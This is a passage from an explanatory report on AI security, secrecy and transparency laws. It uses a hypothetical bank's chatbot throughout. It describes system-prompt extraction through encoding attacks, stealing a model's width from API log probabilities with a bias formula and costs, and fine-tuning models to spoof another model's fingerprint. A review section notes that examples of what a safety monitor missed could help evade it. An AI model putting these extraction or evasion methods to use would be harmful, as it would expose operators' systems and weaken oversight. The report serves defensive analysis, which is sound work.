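A provider can also make its model imitate another model's fingerprint instead of blurring its own. In *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"*, Zhang, Li and Wang (2026) fine-tuned small models so that fingerprinting tools would misidentify them as larger ones. They trained the small model on the large model's answers to the kinds of question that the tools use. They also had the small model produce several answers to each question, used a copy of the fingerprinting tool to pick the one most like the large model's, and trained the small model further on those picks.

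Against LLMmap, the altered models passed as larger models from the same family in 76 to 95 per cent of attempts. An altered Gemma model, for example, passed as a Gemma more than three times its size 95 per cent of the time. Across families, the success rate against LLMmap was 0 per cent in one test and 6 per cent in the other. Against a second tool, which analyses the style of ordinary answers, success rates across families were above 95 per cent.

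A bank could in principle use this method to mislead attackers. But an attacker using LLMmap would probably still identify the right model family, and the bank would have to know which fingerprinting methods to prepare for.

Dishonest providers have a stronger motive to use it, because they can charge for a large model while running a cheap one. The altered Gemma scored 38 per cent on a general knowledge test, the same as before the change, while the model it imitated scored 59 per cent. Customers who checked the model's identity with LLMmap would probably be satisfied, despite getting worse answers than they had paid for.

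### System prompts

A language model processes its system prompt along with the user's message, so a user's message can cause it to repeat the prompt. An attacker can try many wordings through the public interface. Some attacks get the model to return its instructions in an encoded form, which can get past a filter that looks for the original words. *Evaluation and Hardening of LLM System Instructions Against Extraction via Encoding Attacks* (2026) notes that researchers have seldom studied this type of attack systematically.

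The attacker can't be sure the result is genuine, since models sometimes invent plausible text. The same wording in several separate conversations would be good evidence that it is. Even a partial copy can be enough if it shows which tools the system has or which requests it must refuse.

The simplest defence is to tell the model in its system prompt not to reveal that prompt. This instruction greatly weakened every attack tested in *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings* (2026), reducing recovery of the prompts' essential content even more than recovery of their general wording. However, none of these attacks was designed to get round a defence, so the result is weak evidence of how well the instruction would work against an attacker who expects and tries to overcome it.

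An operator can also check queries before they reach the model. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) describes a system called AdvGuard that looks for signs of extraction in a user's queries and blocks risky ones. It is designed for models that may leak their prompts if asked in the right way, so it doesn't rely on the model following instructions. Because AdvGuard doesn't check the model's answers, it can't detect whether a leak has already happened. It also needs to link queries to the right user session, so an attacker who spreads queries over several accounts might be harder to catch.

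Retraining the model to keep its prompt secret is less practical for a company that hosts many applications on one model. *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (2026) points out that changes made for one application could worsen the others, and that running a separate version for each would cost too much.

### Model dimensions from API outputs

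Some programming interfaces (APIs) return numbers as well as text, and these numbers can reveal part of a model's architecture. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it first produces a short list of numbers called the hidden state. Its final layer turns the hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores determine each token's probability.

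The hidden state might contain 4,096 numbers and the vocabulary 100,000 tokens. The scores for all 100,000 tokens then depend on only 4,096 numbers, and an attacker can detect this. If the hidden state had just two numbers, the scores for any prompt would be a weighted sum of the scores for two unrelated prompts the attacker had already tried. For a larger hidden state, the attacker collects lists of scores until every new list is a weighted sum of earlier ones. The number of independent lists is the size of the hidden state, also known as the model's width.

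Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, used this method on OpenAI's models. The API did not return full lists of scores, only the log probabilities of the five likeliest tokens. But it let users add a bias to the score of any token they chose, a feature that helps customers to encourage or block particular words. An attacker could add a large bias, B, to four tokens at a time, which pushed them into the top five alongside the token that was normally likeliest. If y is a token's returned log probability and z is its original score, then for each boosted token i and the normally likeliest token R:

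zᵢ − z_R = yᵢ − y_R − B

The attacker could reconstruct the full list by repeating this for the rest of the vocabulary. This would take 25,000 queries per list for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, although the attacker needs only some of the tokens to find the width.

Carlini and colleagues spent about $1 to find that OpenAI's ada model had a width of 1,024. For about $4 more, they recovered its entire final layer, apart from an unknown mathematical transformation. They also found the widths of two versions of gpt-3.5-turbo, for about $200 and $800. OpenAI confirmed these widths and asked the researchers not to publish them.

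At about the same time, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) published an estimate of 4,096 for the width of gpt-3.5-turbo in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*. Their measurements gave a width between 4,600 and 4,650, but they settled on 4,096 because developers usually choose powers of two and because errors in the data would make the width look too large. From this they guessed that the model used about 7 billion parameters at a time.

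The width gives an attacker little more than a rough idea of a model's size. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical use for the recovered layer and no obvious way to extend the attack to the layers beneath it.

OpenAI and Google changed their APIs in response to block the attack or make it more expensive. Carlini and colleagues suggest, among other options, preventing customers from using the bias and seeing probabilities in the same query, which would make the attack about ten times as expensive. The attack would still be possible because an attacker can raise a token's bias until the model outputs that token, and the bias required reveals the token's score.

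Removing the bias feature would stop every method known to Finlayson and colleagues, but would also take a useful tool from customers. A provider could instead mislead attackers about the model's width. Carlini and colleagues made GPT-2's width look like 1,024 instead of 768 by adding small random components to its final layer.

### Rate limits and coarser outputs

A rate limit restricts how many queries a user can make in a given time. How much it helps depends on how many queries the attack needs.

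| What the attacker learns | Method | Queries to the target |
|---|---|---|
| Model, from 9 candidates | Three chosen queries (Kurian and colleagues) | 3 |
| Model, from 27 candidates | AdaptPrint | 6 |
| Model, from 42 candidates | LLMmap | 8 |
| Model, from 42 candidates | LLMmap with everyday prompts | 30 |
| Width of ada | Carlini and colleagues | Under 2 million |
| Width of gpt-3.5-turbo | Carlini and colleagues | Under 40 million |

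No workable rate limit would prevent fingerprinting, since a customer may well send eight messages in one conversation. A limit does more against attacks that need millions of queries. At 1,000 queries a day, two million would take one account about five and a half years. An attacker with 2,000 accounts could finish in a day, so the provider would also have to detect accounts that work together. Carlini and colleagues warn that this means storing and comparing all users' queries, which puts their privacy at risk.

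Rate limits also restrict trial and error, such as testing many versions of an injected message. But an attacker who has identified the model can do this testing elsewhere, as Pasquini and colleagues point out, and return to the application only for the final attempt. The bank would see only a few harmless questions before the finished attack.

Coarser outputs reduce what the attacker learns from each query. If the bank's fraud model returns a score from 0 to 100 per cent with one decimal place, each of the 1,001 possible answers can carry up to 10 bits of information. An answer of "approved" or "declined" can carry at most one. An attacker who needed 1,000 bits to build a good copy would therefore require at least 100 scores or 1,000 approved-or-declined answers. If the bank allowed 50 test payments a day, collecting them would take at least two days with scores and 20 days without. Most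 answers are partly predictable and carry less than the maximum, so the attacker would probably need longer.

Shortening the list of token scores that a system returns may not stop it from leaking information. *What do your logits know?* (2026) tested whether a model's token scores reveal attributes that the user's query did not ask about. The top 20 scores predicted some of these attributes better than chance, though less accurately than fuller information did.

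Coarsening text is much harder than coarsening scores. Identifying one of 27 models takes less than five bits of information, and a useful paragraph contains far more than that. The bank could remove most of the traces by having its chatbot choose from a set of approved replies, but customers with unusual questions would then get poor answers.

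## Arguments over secrecy and what withholding costs

An attacker can often identify the model behind a chatbot by asking a handful of ordinary questions, so a bank that hides the model's name can't count on it staying secret. Cryptographers faced the same problem long before computers existed and concluded that nobody should depend on keeping a design secret. Security specialists still disagree about how far that conclusion applies outside cryptography.

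### Kerckhoffs, Shannon and the replaceable key

In 1883, the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs set out six requirements for a military cipher. Petitcolas (2023), in *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, translates the second as saying that the system "must not require secrecy", so that an enemy could steal it without causing trouble. The third is that users must be able to remember the key without notes and change it whenever they like.

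Kerckhoffs's reasons were practical. The French army used a secret codebook, and the more officers who held a copy, the more likely it was that one would lose or betray it. Kerckhoffs wanted a method that military schools could teach openly and neighbouring countries could copy. Some officers thought a cipher needed to hold for only three or four hours, because orders soon go out of date. Kerckhoffs replied that some messages matter for much longer, and that an enemy who breaks one message can immediately read all the others sent with the same key.

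Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, assumed in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949) that the enemy knows the system. He called this assumption "pessimistic and hence safe, but in the long run realistic", since a designer must expect the enemy to learn how the system works eventually.

Some people objected that the enemy often doesn't know which system is in use. Shannon's second answer was that this uncertainty can count as part of the key. On this view, a bank that hides which of 27 equally likely models it runs adds about 4.75 bits to its key. Modern encryption keys commonly have 128 bits. An attacker would have to try at most 27 models, compared with up to about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible 128-bit keys.

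An AI system has real keys too, such as passwords and access tokens that let an agent use other services. The bank can replace a stolen token in minutes, which makes the stolen one useless. It can change a filter's threshold just as quickly, although the new value is probably close to the old one. The model's weaknesses are much harder to change. They come from training, so the developer has to retrain the model, test it and deploy it again, which can take weeks or months. The new model may have many of the same weaknesses, for the same reason that attacks transfer between models trained on similar data.

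The analogy also fails for a more basic reason. An attacker who knows everything about a good cipher except the key has no practical shortcut to breaking it, but nobody yet knows how to build a language model or an image classifier with that property. In the experiments on classifiers described earlier, attackers who had the exact model often succeeded without having to uncover any secret.

People draw opposite conclusions from this. Some conclude that organisations should rely on the parts of the system that do pass Kerckhoffs's test, such as a login, or a permission setting that stops the chatbot from making payments regardless of any injected message. Others conclude that a model that can't withstand a well-informed attacker needs secrecy more than a cipher does. The second conclusion holds only for facts that attackers can't get another way. The largest measured advantage to attackers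 came from having the model itself, which is a reason to guard the model file more than its description.

Petitcolas derives from Kerckhoffs's second and third requirements the general rule that every secret is a possible point of failure, so a system should have few secrets and they should be easy to replace. By that rule, it is better to depend on a secret threshold than on a secret base model.

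### Secrecy as one layer

Defenders of secrecy reply that they don't propose to rely on it alone. A missing fact can force an attacker to make more attempts, and each attempt gives the defender a chance to notice. Suppose that an attacker who knows the bank's model needs 10 attempts, one who doesn't needs 30, and the bank's monitoring independently catches 5 per cent of attempts. The chances of getting through unnoticed are:

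informed attacker: 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60 per cent

uninformed attacker: 0.95³⁰ ≈ 21 per cent

Secrecy helps here only because the bank monitors its system. Without monitoring, both attackers would get through, and the second would just take longer. Secrecy would also stop helping if the second attacker made the extra attempts on a private proxy model, where the bank couldn't see them.

Defenders seldom learn when secrecy has failed, a weakness that most other layers of defence don't share. A stolen password may show up as a strange login, but if a former employee tells a friend which base model a bank uses, the bank has no record of it and will go on treating the name as secret.

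### When disclosure helps defenders more

In *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, Swire (2001), a law professor who had worked on privacy and computer security in the Clinton White House, tries to specify when secrecy works. He compares a secret defence to a pit covered with leaves. The first intruder may fall in, but later ones will walk round it if the first survives, or if a companion sees the fall and tells the others. Hiding a defence therefore works best against a first attack, and its value depends on how often attackers can try, how much they learn each time and how easily they share it.

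Swire published a fuller version in 2004, *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*. According to Cybersecurity Wiki's summary, the paper classifies disclosures by how much they help attackers and how much they help defenders, which gives four cases. The table has an example of each from the bank.

| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain: the year the chatbot launched | Open source: the name of a public model that anyone can find in the bank's app |
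| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military: the exact score at which the bank blocks a payment | Information sharing: an unfixed flaw in a model that many banks use |

Disclosing a weakness does more for defenders when the defenders are a software company and its users than when they are an army. An army can tell its own units about the weakness in private and order them to fix it, so it gains little from telling the world. A software company may have millions of users whom it can't reach without also reaching attackers, and it can't order any of them to install a fix.

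Whether an AI system is more like the army or the software company depends partly on how the developer delivers it. Swire's conditions give different results for a model that ships unchanged inside a phone app than for one that an operator hosts and updates often.

| Condition | Static model in an app | Frequently updated hosted model |
|---|---|---|
| How unique is the defence? | Every phone has the same file | The prompt, filter and thresholds may be unique, but many companies use the same base model |
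| How often can attackers try? | Without limit, on their own phones and out of sight | As often as their accounts and the rate limit allow, with the operator able to keep records |
| How much do they learn? | The scores, and often the whole model | The answer, plus any scores the operator returns |
| How long is shared knowledge useful? | Until users install a new model | Until the operator changes the relevant part |

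The model in the bank's app meets none of the conditions. Swire's example of packaged software is similar. A designer who booby-traps eleven of twelve routes into a program will stop an attacker with a single copy, but an attacker with many copies can lose eleven and still find the safe route. The bank gains almost nothing by hiding the name of the base model in its app, while customers and researchers could make good use of that information.

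With the hosted model, an update can put attackers back where they were before their first attack, but only against the part that changed. If the bank rewrites its filter every week, last week's recipe for getting past it may stop working, but a weakness in the base model would remain. Replacing the base model would deal with that, but an attacker could identify the new one with about six more questions. Swire acknowledges that changing software can also introduce new faults and that legitimate users have to adapt to the changes.

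Swire makes an exception for surveillance, because an attacker who falls into a hidden pit learns where it is but can be filmed repeatedly without discovering a hidden camera. A filter that refuses a request is like the pit, since the refusal shows the attacker which wording to avoid. A monitor that silently records suspicious conversations for staff to review is more like the camera, and repeated attacks needn't reveal what triggers it. The bank would give the trigger away, however, if it closed an account seconds after each suspicious message. On security grounds alone, monitoring is among the better candidates for secrecy, although Swire adds that there may be other reasons for openness about surveillance.

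The model's weak point is that it requires estimates nobody can make with confidence. Swire used the letter L for how much an attacker learns from each attack. In Shostack + Friends Blog's *Swire on Disclosure* (2004), the security specialist Adam Shostack argued that L is harder to estimate than Swire allowed, and that defenders who underestimate it will make bad decisions, such as assuming that attackers need weeks to work something out. Shostack also pointed out that attackers trade information and that outsiders can't tell how well this underground market works. Swire agreed that L is often hard to estimate, and added that there is less reason to withhold information if attackers need only enough of it to keep trying.

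In 2001, the experts whom Swire interviewed thought that knowledge of attacks spread surprisingly slowly, because many attackers followed a written script and were stuck if a step failed. This gave obscurity a practical, if limited, benefit. That estimate is now out of date, because an attacker can ask an AI agent why a step failed.

Readers of a security mailing list raised a different criticism. *Response to comments on Security and Obscurity* (Swire, 2004), which replies to them, describes the project as asking how far Kerckhoffs's assumption generalises. One reader, Barry Fitzgerald, objected that Swire had exaggerated the conflict between soldiers and programmers. He argued that supporters of free software expect disclosure of programs that people receive, so that they can inspect and change them, but that a company owes outsiders no disclosure of a program it writes for its own use.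 Under this distinction, the bank would have to be open about the model in its app but not the one on its servers. The distinction leaves out people who are subject to a model's decisions but never receive a copy of it, such as a customer whose payment the fraud model blocks.

### What customers and researchers lose

Withholding makes it harder for outsiders to find flaws. Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprints of Trust*, argue from the history of open-source software. They say openness led people to find more flaws and, through coordinated reporting and shared records, to fix them faster, although early critics had warned that published code would help attackers. They work for Red Hat, which sells open-source software, and they offer no measurements for AI. The parallel is also incomplete, because outsiders can write a repair for open code but can only report a fault in a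 closed model and wait. Such reports are still valuable, as when Anthropic fixed a reported flaw in Claude Code Action within a week.

The harm to customers is easier to see. Suppose the bank buys AI tools from twenty suppliers and a researcher announces a serious flaw in a popular document store. If the suppliers have listed their components, the bank can search the lists that afternoon. If they haven't, it has to write to all twenty and wait for replies, while attackers can try the exploit on everyone without knowing who uses the document store.

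Sidhpurwala and colleagues say the missing facts often concern the software around the model. Most published system cards describe the model in detail but leave out details such as access rules, stored conversations and connected services. For an assistant that searches company documents, the risk often depends more on who can read the document store than on which model writes the answers. If such an assistant leaked a customer's file, an investigator without this information might blame the model when the cause was a cache that kept data too long.

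Concealing which model a service runs also protects dishonest suppliers. Operators can have legitimate reasons for doing so, and Li and colleagues mention the freedom to upgrade and customise as well as protection from attacks designed for a particular model. But concealment also lets a company sell a service based on a model whose licence forbids commercial use, or charge for an expensive model while running a cheap one. Fingerprinting can expose some of this, but a dishonest supplier can evade it. If a supplier changes the model without telling customers, any safety tests they ran before buying the system are also out of date.

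Developers benefit from withholding information, while most of these drawbacks fall on other people. Developers also have reasons to withhold it that are unrelated to attackers. Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*, a summary of later work by Swire, treats security and competition as separate motives, each weighed on its own. A trade secret may be worth keeping even if publishing it would make the system safer. In the 2001 draft, Swire expected companies with monopoly power to hide more than is good for society, and government agencies to do the same because they face no market test.

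*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, by researchers at Stanford and other universities, gave 13 AI developers transparency scores out of 100. The average fell from 58 the year before to 40, partly because the researchers changed the questions. Developers disclosed least about training data, computing power and what happens after release. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. These companies face similar attackers, so the wide spread suggests that commercial choices explain much of the secrecy. The index did not measure whether the more open companies suffered more attacks.

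Some information is also missing because of neglect. Appel (2025), in *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security*, cites a study of model cards in which fewer than half of the models had a card, and fewer than 20 per cent of the cards had anything under risks and limitations. In another study that Appel reviews, almost two thirds of the practitioners interviewed rated security as important, but 24 per cent had not heard of any of the common attacks the interviewers mentioned, so that group is unlikely to be leaving fields blank to prevent them.

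### The "roadmap" dispute

People disagree most sharply about the bill of materials, a machine-readable list of the software, models and data in a product. Critics call it a roadmap for attackers. Someone who obtains the list for the bank's chatbot can look up the published flaws in each component and choose an exploit without sending the bank a message.

The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which led early government work on software bills of materials, answered this in a 2021 fact sheet. It accepted that attackers could use the lists but thought they helped defenders far more, and called a list a "roadmap for the defender". It also noted that large indiscriminate attacks succeed without knowledge of what a target's software contains. The honeypot results are consistent with this, since visitors tried exploits for software that the decoys didn't run.

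Official support has since widened. In September 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the National Security Agency and agencies from more than a dozen other countries jointly called for greater use of these lists. MITRE's ATLAS, which advises organisations to limit public information, also recommends an AI bill of materials to protect against compromised suppliers.

These positions are compatible because a supplier can make a list without publishing it. The 2021 fact sheet let suppliers decide who sees their lists, and the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to draw one up but not to publish it. The bank can therefore demand a full list from its chatbot supplier and keep it confidential. This removes much of the "roadmap" objection, but not all of it, because a list sent to a thousand customers will probably leak.

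An AI bill of materials lists datasets as well as software, and the case for open publication is weaker for the names of the datasets. A supplier can usually fix a flawed software library by installing a corrected version, so defenders benefit quickly from knowing that the library is there. If an attacker has poisoned a training dataset, the supplier may have to retrain the model, which takes longer. Customers who know that the model used the dataset can restrict what the model does in the meantime, but the attacker has longer to use that information. Dataset names also help attackers to build proxies.

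### What evaluators saw and the public did not

Confidential sharing can show how much a public document leaves out. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in redacted form in August, argues that the company's models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer didn't intend). The argument depends partly on how well the company monitors the models' activity.

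In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the report's internal version for METR, an evaluation organisation. Their best guess was that the risk had indeed been low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of safeguards or alignment training. Examples missing from the public version led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

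Anyone who read only the redacted report would therefore have been too confident in the monitoring. Withholding the examples may have been justified, since details of what a monitor missed can help someone evade it, and Swire's analysis favours secrecy most strongly for monitoring. But outsiders also needed those examples more than any other facts to judge the company's claim. Giving them to a reviewer was a reasonable compromise, because the public learned that the monitoring had weaknesses without learning how to exploit them.

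How much readers can trust such a compromise depends on its terms. Anthropic could have redacted the October review or stopped METR from publishing it. It did neither, and Jurkovic and colleagues made only minor edits during Anthropic's check, without changing their conclusions. But when a company has a veto and no critical review appears, readers can't tell whether the reviewers found nothing or the company blocked their review.

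METR had better terms the following month for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic supplied extensive non-public data and could still redact it, but METR had the right to disclose whether the company had done so and whether any finding depended heavily on the redacted material. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. It also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. Readers can't check that judgement, but they can learn whether redactions affected it.

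### Two proposals for publishing more

Two proposals from 2025 would have developers write more about security, and they differ in how they treat attackers who read it.

Appel would add a security section to the standard model card. It has five parts:

- a risk analysis, covering how sensitive the data is, who has access to the model and what an attacker could gain
- the sources of the training and test data, and any steps taken to clean them
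- protections applied to the model itself, including whether it carries a watermark
- defences against copying, including how many queries a user may make in a given time
- the results of security tests, such as simulated attacks

Appel also proposes new questions for the documents that accompany datasets, including whether anyone has successfully attacked the dataset before. The answer would help developers choose data, and attackers would learn little from it about how to repeat the attack.

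Other entries are riskier. If the bank publishes a limit of 500 queries a day, an attacker knows to stop at 499. Appel acknowledges that the section might help adversaries design attacks, especially on public models, but doesn't say which entries to withhold or from whom.

Much of the benefit that Appel expects comes from making developers think about security while they fill in the section, which would happen even if the document stayed inside the company. Appel suggests testing whether the new format improves security by having some staff use it, attacking their systems and their colleagues' systems in the same way, and comparing the results. To learn whether publication harms security, the testers would also have to give the completed sections to half of the attackers.

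*Blueprints of Trust*, by Sidhpurwala and colleagues, addresses the threat from attackers directly and proposes a "hazard-aware system card" that developers would update with every release. The card would describe the system's structure, its data flows and the exact versions of its main models, with links to a bill of materials. It would also list known hazards, the safeguard against each one and the flaws the developer has fixed, with reference numbers like those for ordinary software flaws. Developers would share precise methods of attack, test prompts and filter thresholds only with trusted recipients.

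This is the better starting point, because it separates facts customers need from facts useful mainly to attackers. The line is harder to draw than the proposal suggests. In the proposal's worked example, users get dangerous medical advice from a health chatbot by framing their questions around celebrity wellness trends. The developer strengthens the safeguards and publishes an entry describing the problem as a bypass "via social/pop-culture framing". The entry contains no prompts, but a reader could easily try the same trick with athletes or film characters.

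The card also makes entries for the open-source components, the hosting platform and the design of any agents optional, so a supplier could leave out the document store that a customer most needs to know about. Sidhpurwala and colleagues want software to fill in the card automatically from sources that include the filter's thresholds, which elsewhere they want to keep private. A developer would therefore need to generate a public card and a restricted one from the same data.

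They also suggest offering the cards at public addresses where customers' software, including AI agents, could fetch and compare them. An attacker's agent could also collect thousands of cards and pick out every company running a newly vulnerable version. Requiring a customer login for the version numbers would make that harder while leaving the general description open to everyone.

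## What transparency laws require and what they let developers withhold

An organisation can withhold a fact for security reasons only if no law requires it to publish that fact. Transparency laws usually require organisations to give the technical detail to regulators or customers and to publish a simpler account. Most of the duties to publish apply to companies that develop the largest models, suppliers of AI for sensitive decisions such as hiring and lending, and public bodies.

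The bank in the earlier examples would have few of these duties. The European Union's AI Act, the broadest of the laws, treats credit scoring as high-risk but exempts systems that detect financial fraud, so its high-risk rules don't cover the bank's fraud model. Customers must be able to tell that the chatbot is an AI system, but the Act doesn't require the bank to disclose which model the chatbot uses.

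### High-risk systems in the European Union

The AI Act distinguishes between a provider, which develops an AI system and supplies it under its own name, and a deployer, which uses the system in its work. If a bank buys a credit-scoring system, the supplier is the provider and the bank is the deployer. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the Act, gives the current wording of their duties.

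The supplier must write technical documentation showing authorities and independent assessors how the system meets the Act's requirements. The documentation covers the system's design, training data and security measures, but the supplier doesn't have to publish it.

The bank receives instructions for use, which must state how accurate, robust and secure the system was in testing, and any "known and foreseeable circumstances" that could change those results. Where appropriate, they also cover the system's performance for particular groups of people and the input data it needs.

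The supplier must also enter the system in an EU database. According to the European Commission's *Article 71*, most of the information in it will be public. Under Annex VIII of the Act, an entry includes a short description of the system's data and operating logic and an electronic copy of the instructions for use.

The instructions will therefore reach attackers as well as customers. Someone planning to submit false loan applications could look up when the system is least accurate. The Act has no general security exception that would let the supplier leave this out, but the supplier has some control over how much detail to give. For example, it could warn that accuracy falls for applicants with short credit histories without giving the score at which the bank refuses a loan.

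As an exception, providers register systems for policing, migration, asylum and border control in a secure section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can read. Entries there omit the instructions for use and the description of the data and operating logic. An authority that wants those details has to get them from the technical documentation. Systems that control critical infrastructure, such as electricity and water supplies, go into national registers instead, according to the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

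Most of these duties do not apply yet. In July 2026 the EU adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act. It postpones the main high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The article on registration is not postponed, but it depends on postponed rules that determine which systems are high-risk, so suppliers probably have nothing to register before December 2027. Most systems already in use by then will be exempt until their design changes significantly.

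The Omnibus also shortened some database entries. A provider may conclude that a system with a listed use is not high-risk, for example because it performs only a minor task. The provider still has to register the system and name the exemption it relies on, but no longer has to summarise its reasons or list the countries where the system is available. The European Union justified the change on grounds of compliance costs, not security. Authorities can still request the provider's full assessment, but the public cannot see it.

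### General-purpose models in the European Union

The European Commission's *Article 53* contains the Act's separate rules for general-purpose models, such as GPT-6 and Claude, which can do many kinds of task and which other companies build on. Margoni and King (2026) call these rules a "tiered transparency architecture" because providers owe different information to regulators, business customers and the public.

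Regulators can request technical documentation on how the provider trained, tested and evaluated the model. The provider must also give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations and to meet their own legal duties, although it can protect its trade secrets. The Act's annexes require both disclosures to include the model's architecture and number of parameters.

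Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires providers to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the training content, with no explicit security exception. Under the official template, providers must name large public datasets and list the web domains that supplied the most scraped content, generally the top tenth. The dataset names are probably more useful to an attacker than the domain list, because large, active websites seldom let their domains lapse, so an attacker can rarely buy them.

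Developers of open-source models do not have to produce the first two documents if they publish the model's weights along with information on its architecture and use. Some developers can therefore avoid paperwork by releasing what MITRE advises organisations to consider withholding. The exemption does not cover models that pose "systemic risks", a category that includes the most capable ones.

Providers of those models can follow a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they meet their additional safety duties. Signatories publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports, but only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. They can remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safety or security measures. They give the fuller versions to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

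The Omnibus left this arrangement largely intact. It removed the Commission's power to approve the code through a formal legal act, because such codes have "limited legal effect". The Commission must still publish its view of whether a code is adequate, and providers can rely on an adequate code to demonstrate compliance.

A company can't refuse to give a regulator a required document merely because an attacker could misuse it. The Act deals with that risk by requiring regulators to keep the document confidential. The Act's *Recital 167* lists what they must protect, including trade secrets and public and national security. A regulator's collection of these documents would be a valuable target for attackers, and the Act requires authorities to secure it and to request only what they strictly need.

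A company that supplies a model or tool for a high-risk system must agree in writing with the system's provider on what information and technical access the provider will get. Under the omnibus amendments, breaking this rule can now lead to a fine. The rule exempts freely available open-source tools, but not general-purpose models.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to frontier developers, meaning companies that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists their main duties: publishing a safety framework and a report on each new model, and sending catastrophic risk assessments and incident reports to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Some of these duties apply only to large developers,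 those with annual revenue above $500 million.

According to ZwillGen, the report on a new model must include the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on them. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and say whether outside evaluators took part. A model card or system card can serve as the report. None of these items requires the developer to disclose the model's architecture or the threshold of a safety filter.

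The safety framework is more sensitive because a large developer must describe in it, among other things, how it protects the weights of unreleased models from theft. A detailed description could help a thief, so the law lets developers redact what they publish where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law.

A developer that redacts something must "describe the character and justification of the redaction" as far as the underlying concern allows, and must keep the unredacted information for five years. For example, a developer that blacks out a paragraph about access to model weights might note that it describes security controls, and would still have the original if the state investigated.

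Incident reports go to the state instead of the public. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains that a developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Officials must consider trade secrets, cybersecurity and public safety before sharing a report with other parts of government. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) adds that the reports are exempt from the state's public records law, so neither attackers nor journalists can get them by filing a request.

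A second California law, AB 2013, covers many more companies. According to the summary in the California Legislature's *SB 53*, developers of generative AI systems released since 2022 must post documentation about their training data if they make the systems publicly available to Californians. The documentation includes the sources or owners of the datasets, the types of data, and whether and why the developer cleaned or altered the data. Fine-tuning can make a company a developer under this law. A bank that fine-tuned an open model for a public chatbot in California might have to publish a summary of its training data, even though SB 53 would not apply to it.

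AB 2013 exempts some systems entirely, such as those whose sole purpose is security or those built for national defence and available only to federal bodies. It has no redaction clause like the one in SB 53, but it requires only a high-level summary, so developers still have considerable freedom over how much to reveal.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed the original in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendments brought it close to California's SB 53. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* says that developers must publish a report on each new frontier model, which can be a model card with the required items, and may redact it to protect interests such as trade secrets and cybersecurity.

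The RAISE Act does not cover companies that only use, host or build applications on other companies' models (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The bank could therefore keep its chatbot's tools, retrieval sources and base model out of public documents without breaching the Act.

### Public bodies in the United Kingdom and the United States

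The UK has no equivalent law for private AI developers, but its public bodies have a form for describing the algorithmic tools they use, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS). It has been mandatory for central government departments since February 2024. The *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) applies this requirement to tools that significantly influence decisions about the public or interact with the public directly. The form covers more than most private companies have to publish, including details of datasets and system architecture.

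Officials decide what to leave out by imagining that someone has requested a complete record under the Freedom of Information Act. They publish what they would release, and they remove or make less specific what they would have to redact. If they couldn't confirm to the requester that the tool exists, they publish no record, though the government expects this to be rare.

The exemptions policy recommends using vaguer wording rather than leaving fields blank. A department worried that people might game a tool can describe the type of data it uses without naming each source, or summarise how it works without giving the exact architecture. If a whole field must be withheld, the policy recommends marking it "EXEMPT" and giving a reason. One sample reason is that details of the datasets could help malicious actors evade a defence tool.

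Commercial secrecy is a weaker reason to withhold information. Departments should apply that exemption carefully and tell suppliers, before they bid, what the government expects to publish. A company that sells a tool for deciding benefit claims should accept more openness than one that sells to other businesses.

The policy depends on departments finding and listing their own tools. *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) describes how the government asked each organisation to map the tools it uses, starting in March 2024. The current commitment, set out in *Publish a record of algorithmic tools using the ATRS*, also lets departments that haven't yet published a record show how they plan to do so. A missing record could therefore mean an exemption, a delay or an oversight.

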